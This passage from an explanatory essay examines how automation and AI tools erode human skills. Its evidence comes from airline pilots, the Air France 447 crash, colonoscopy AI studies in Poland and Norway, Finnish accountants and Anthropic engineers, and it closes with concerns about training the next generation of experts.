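All but one pilot made at least one of these errors. Almost all the pilots could operate the radio equipment, so they hadn't forgotten how it worked. But they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what to do next, which Casner described to Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work".

Nobody had tested these pilots before they began using the computers, so we don't know how much skill they had lost. Uneven practice may explain part of the difference between the two kinds of skill. Eleven of the 16 said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off, but none practiced navigating by radio beacons. The 1971 experiment doesn't have this problem, because its participants stopped practicing everything at once, and their mental skills still faded faster.

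Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots can keep their navigation skills by following along while the computer navigates. Consistent with this, pilots who more often reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors. But pilots whose minds tend to wander might make more errors regardless of how closely they had followed the computer during their careers.

The pilots also had to deal with faulty instruments after the experimenters secretly disabled the automatic warnings. All the pilots noticed a problem with the altimeter, but five didn't compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, which were correct, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude.

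In the most serious failure, every airspeed reading was wrong. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until they got a warning that the aircraft was about to stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift, so the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. Half of the pilots solved the problem after at most two warnings, and the rest set off between 4 and 13. Pilots who said they had practiced with puzzling instruments at their airline did no better, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

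### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus was flying over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. Four minutes and 23 seconds later the aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board.

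The two copilots of Air France Flight 447 destabilized the aircraft with inappropriate control movements. They didn't connect the missing airspeed readings with the procedure for them, and the crew never recognized that the aircraft had stalled. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* adds that the copilots had raised the nose and a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

This is very close to what Bainbridge described. The automatic system stopped without notice, and the people who had been watching it had little time to deal with an unusual problem. But it isn't a clear case of deskilling. According to AVweb, the copilots had never been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeeds, so they had no such skill to lose. Flying ordinary approaches by hand wouldn't have taught it to them.

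Several other things contributed. The authorities already knew that ice could block the probes but hadn't made airlines replace them. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected, and by the time he came back the aircraft was in a stall. The copilots also stopped working together effectively. BEA's 41 recommendations cover cockpit design, flight simulators and arrangements for relieving the captain as well as pilot training. Either better probes or a better-practiced crew might have saved the aircraft.

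### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Colonoscopies offer a way to measure doctors' unaided skill in ordinary work. The doctor examines the large intestine with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Clinics judge doctors partly by their detection rate, the share of procedures in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI in colonoscopies in late 2021. The clinics were in a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare doctors' work on days without AI with their work in the three months before the AI arrived. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

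Before they began using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without it, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). Allowing for chance, the true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. A commentary quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025) called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling.

A before-and-after comparison can mislead because other things change at the same time. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its national screening program, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study included 1,382 procedures from the second period, compared with 795 from the first. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each patient, but the researchers had no data on this.

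The patients differed too. The median age of those examined without AI was 62 before the AI arrived and 59 afterward, and the doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8% of younger ones. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age group and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the AI arrived. They couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences, though, and for more than a third of the patients they didn't know the reason for the procedure.

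The results from the days with AI are another reason for caution. The detection rate on those days was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, even though randomized trials have found that AI raises detection by about 8 points on average. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become less thorough on all days, with AI making up for only part of the decline. The gap between 25.3% and 28.4% could also be due to chance.

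The clinic with the highest rate at the start had the largest fall, from 39.7% to 27.6%. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean: an unusually high rate is usually partly due to luck, so the next one tends to be lower. That may explain why some clinics' rates fell further than others, but not why the average of all four fell, unless the clinics joined the study when their rates happened to be high.

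The study did not include a comparison with similar clinics that had no AI during the same months. If the rate at those clinics had fallen from 28% to 24%, only about 2 of the 6 percentage points in Poland would need another explanation, such as AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their work "hypothesis-generating" in their reply to letters about the study, printed with the letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. A year later, *Augmentation or erosion?* still found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only this study.

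### Later studies of colonoscopy

A larger Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm the type of growth.

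| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients and found that these doctors did about as well after losing the AI as before getting it. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so the researchers could have missed a modest change.

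For the experienced doctors, the result is consistent with odds of finding a polyp from 24% lower to 12% higher than before. The 31% reduction in Poland lies outside that range, so the Norwegian doctors probably didn't suffer a lasting loss that large. But AI hadn't helped them find more polyps. They may have paid little attention to it, and so had no reason to lose skill.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors may have kept the ability to find adenomas themselves but got into the habit of waiting for the AI's marks. Both teams cite an eye-tracking experiment which found that doctors' eyes moved less when they had AI. Either cause, habit or lost skill, would have the same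 consequence for a patient whose adenoma is missed on a day without AI.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, describes a three-year study by Okumura and others that also found no decline in doctors' performance in procedures without AI. Doctors who already had high detection rates improved, though they might have done so over three years anyway, and the research team included developers of the AI system. The editorial contrasts this study with the Polish one. All the Polish doctors were highly experienced, but the editorial says the study found a decline "especially among less experienced endoscopists".

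### Accountants who lost their software

Forgotten skills are easier to see when an employer removes a tool completely. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied a Finnish company that had used a specialized program, which they call FixSyst, for over a decade. In 2015 the company replaced it with a general accounting system that automated much less.

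FixSyst handled depreciation, which means gradually writing off the cost of things like machines and vehicles. Finnish companies can write off one amount in their accounts and another for tax. If a company writes off €10,000 in its accounts this year but claims only €6,000 for tax, it can claim the other €4,000 later, but someone has to keep track of it. FixSyst tracked these differences automatically and filled in the tax forms.

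When the accountants had to say what the new system should do, they couldn't give a full list because they didn't know everything FixSyst had been doing. The company left out one function as a "luxury feature". Much later, the accountants found that the balance sheet didn't match because nobody had been making one adjustment for two years.

They recovered by copying FixSyst's tax form into a spreadsheet, comparing their new calculations with FixSyst's old records and writing manuals for one another. Some took courses, and for the hardest cases the company paid FixSyst's maker for advice.

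Only three of the people interviewed had used both systems, and the researchers relied on interviewees' memories. One of the three had never done this work by hand, so she hadn't lost a skill. Still, the missing adjustment is solid evidence that the company no longer understood part of its own accounts. A later paper, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), adds that workers and managers may both fail to notice skills eroding while the software is running.

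The manager was glad his staff understood the work better, but he still wanted more automation, because doing the work by hand took too much time for a business with thin profit margins. He may well have been right. The company had gained a decade of cheap and reliable reports, and when the software was gone, its staff relearned the work without disaster. Keeping a list of what the program did would have been a cheaper precaution.

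### When a lost skill does no harm

In *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, Penttinen argues that companies must let obsolete skills go to benefit from automation. He sees a problem when workers are still accountable for a task they no longer understand well enough to respond if the automation fails.

Van de Sande and colleagues similarly argue, about doctors, that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practice that part less and turn their attention to other things. A doctor who uses AI to look for adenomas might spend more effort on exposing every part of the intestine to the camera. The researchers consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is unavailable, working badly or misleading.

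The Polish doctors needed to detect adenomas unaided because the AI was repeatedly off during the trial. In a clinic where it was always on, patients would depend on how well the doctor and the AI did together, but the doctor would still need to find whatever the AI overlooked. In another of the letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that doctors who look for the AI's marks instead of for polyps will miss the polyps it doesn't mark.

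So losing a skill does little harm if the user doesn't need it to catch the tool's errors, and if she can wait for help or get another tool when hers fails. For most people, long multiplication easily meets both conditions. The accountants' skill met only the second, because they had time to recover but overlooked a missing adjustment. The crew of Air France 447 couldn't wait for help, because they had about four minutes and nobody to ask.

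### Every user, a few specialists or the toolmaker

If a problem can wait, a few specialists can keep the knowledge for everyone, and will probably keep it better than the users would. Suppose a thousand companies use the same accounting program, and each has a difficult case once every five years. A company's own accountant will forget one case before the next arrives, but a team that serves all thousand companies sees about 200 a year and stays in practice. This is why it made sense to buy advice from FixSyst's maker, and why most programmers can leave compiler bugs to the people who maintain compilers.

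It can also leave users dependent on one company, which may raise its prices or close. Specialists need regular practice too. Bainbridge pointed out that telling an operator to call a supervisor is no use if the supervisor has also stopped practicing.

An airline can't send a specialist to an aircraft in flight, so every crew needs the skills. In the United States, according to Casner and colleagues, pilots are allowed to fly without passengers in good visibility after almost two years without flying. The limit is six months for flying by instruments, which is more mentally demanding. Many airlines let pilots turn off the automation now and then to practice, and in 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to promote manual flying when appropriate.

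Practice in flying by hand may not target the skills that fade most. A pilot who steers by hand but follows the flight director's cues gets little practice in scanning the instruments and none in navigating without a computer. Casner and colleagues recommend more frequent practice in navigating and diagnosing faults, some of which pilots could do on an ordinary computer.

Simulators also let people rehearse events too rare or dangerous to practice for real. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021) notes that soldiers must be ready for some tasks they may never perform in their careers, so armed forces rely on such training. But people can't program a simulator with faults they haven't thought of, so Bainbridge recommended practice in general problem-solving for those cases. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

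Hospitals have no rule for working without AI that is comparable to the pilots' six-month limit. Van de Sande and colleagues propose that doctors regularly practice with the AI off, and that hospitals keep separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. The separate records seem clearly worthwhile, because they would show whether doctors' skills are fading. The Norwegian trial weakens the case for compulsory practice. If AI does help doctors find more adenomas, practicing without it on real patients would also mean missing some, which a simulator would avoid.

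Software companies mostly rely on people to review AI-generated code, but requiring review doesn't ensure that the reviewer can still judge the code. Anthropic described this problem in a December 2025 study of its own staff, based on a survey of 132 engineers and researchers and 53 interviews. Some engineers worried that by using the company's AI model Claude, they would lose the skills they needed to supervise it, which Anthropic called a "paradox of supervision". At least one sometimes chose not to use Claude on problems it could easily solve, to stay in practice.

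The study recorded these worries but didn't test whether anyone's skills had declined. Engineers also have an advantage over pilots, because when a program fails they can often restore the previous version and take a day to understand the problem, with an AI to explain the code. But they have less time when approving dozens of changes a day, and a reviewer who no longer recognizes a security hole won't know to stop and study it.

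### Where the next experts come from

The pilots, the Polish doctors and many of Anthropic's engineers learned their work before the tools took it over. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for pilots who learn less hand-flying. Whether anyone will be able to replace these people when they retire is therefore a bigger worry than whether they forget their skills.

People usually become experts by starting with simple work. If AI does that work more cheaply, an employer has less reason to hire beginners. It can still hire experts whom other companies trained, but if every company does this, nobody trains the next generation.

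Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts who each work for 25 years, so 40 retire every year. If half of all beginners become experts, employers need to hire 80 beginners a year to replace them. If they hire only 40, the number of experts will eventually fall to 500, which would be a serious shortage if the profession still needed 1,000. Hiring 40 would be enough if AI let each expert do the work of two, or if better training turned every beginner into an expert.

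There is some evidence that employers are hiring fewer beginners. In August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported from US payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. This is the pattern to expect if the argument is right, but other causes, such as a slump in hiring by technology companies, could produce something similar.

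In October 2025, the Yale Budget Lab found no discernible disruption in the US labor market as a whole. That doesn't contradict the payroll study, because young people in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce. Neither study shows a shortage of experts, which would take years to appear.

Fewer jobs for beginners would matter less if AI helped the beginners who are hired learn faster. So far the evidence from colonoscopy is neutral. The less experienced Norwegian doctors kept no measurable benefit once the AI was gone. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five randomized trials with 3,158 patients and found that AI raised detection while trainees used it. Neither result shows how well trainees will work alone after training, which the review calls the priority question for future research.

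Bainbridge suggested keeping up operators' skills by giving them a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice if that seemed unrealistic. Employers could do something similar for beginners by giving them some work that AI could do faster. A single company has little incentive to pay for this if its trainees can leave for a competitor. Aviation avoids this problem because every pilot needs a license and regulators set the minimum training. Doctors also have to qualify, so medical regulators could require trainees to show that they can find adenomas without AI. Programmers generally don't need a license, so any such training would depend on their employers or their own determination to learn.
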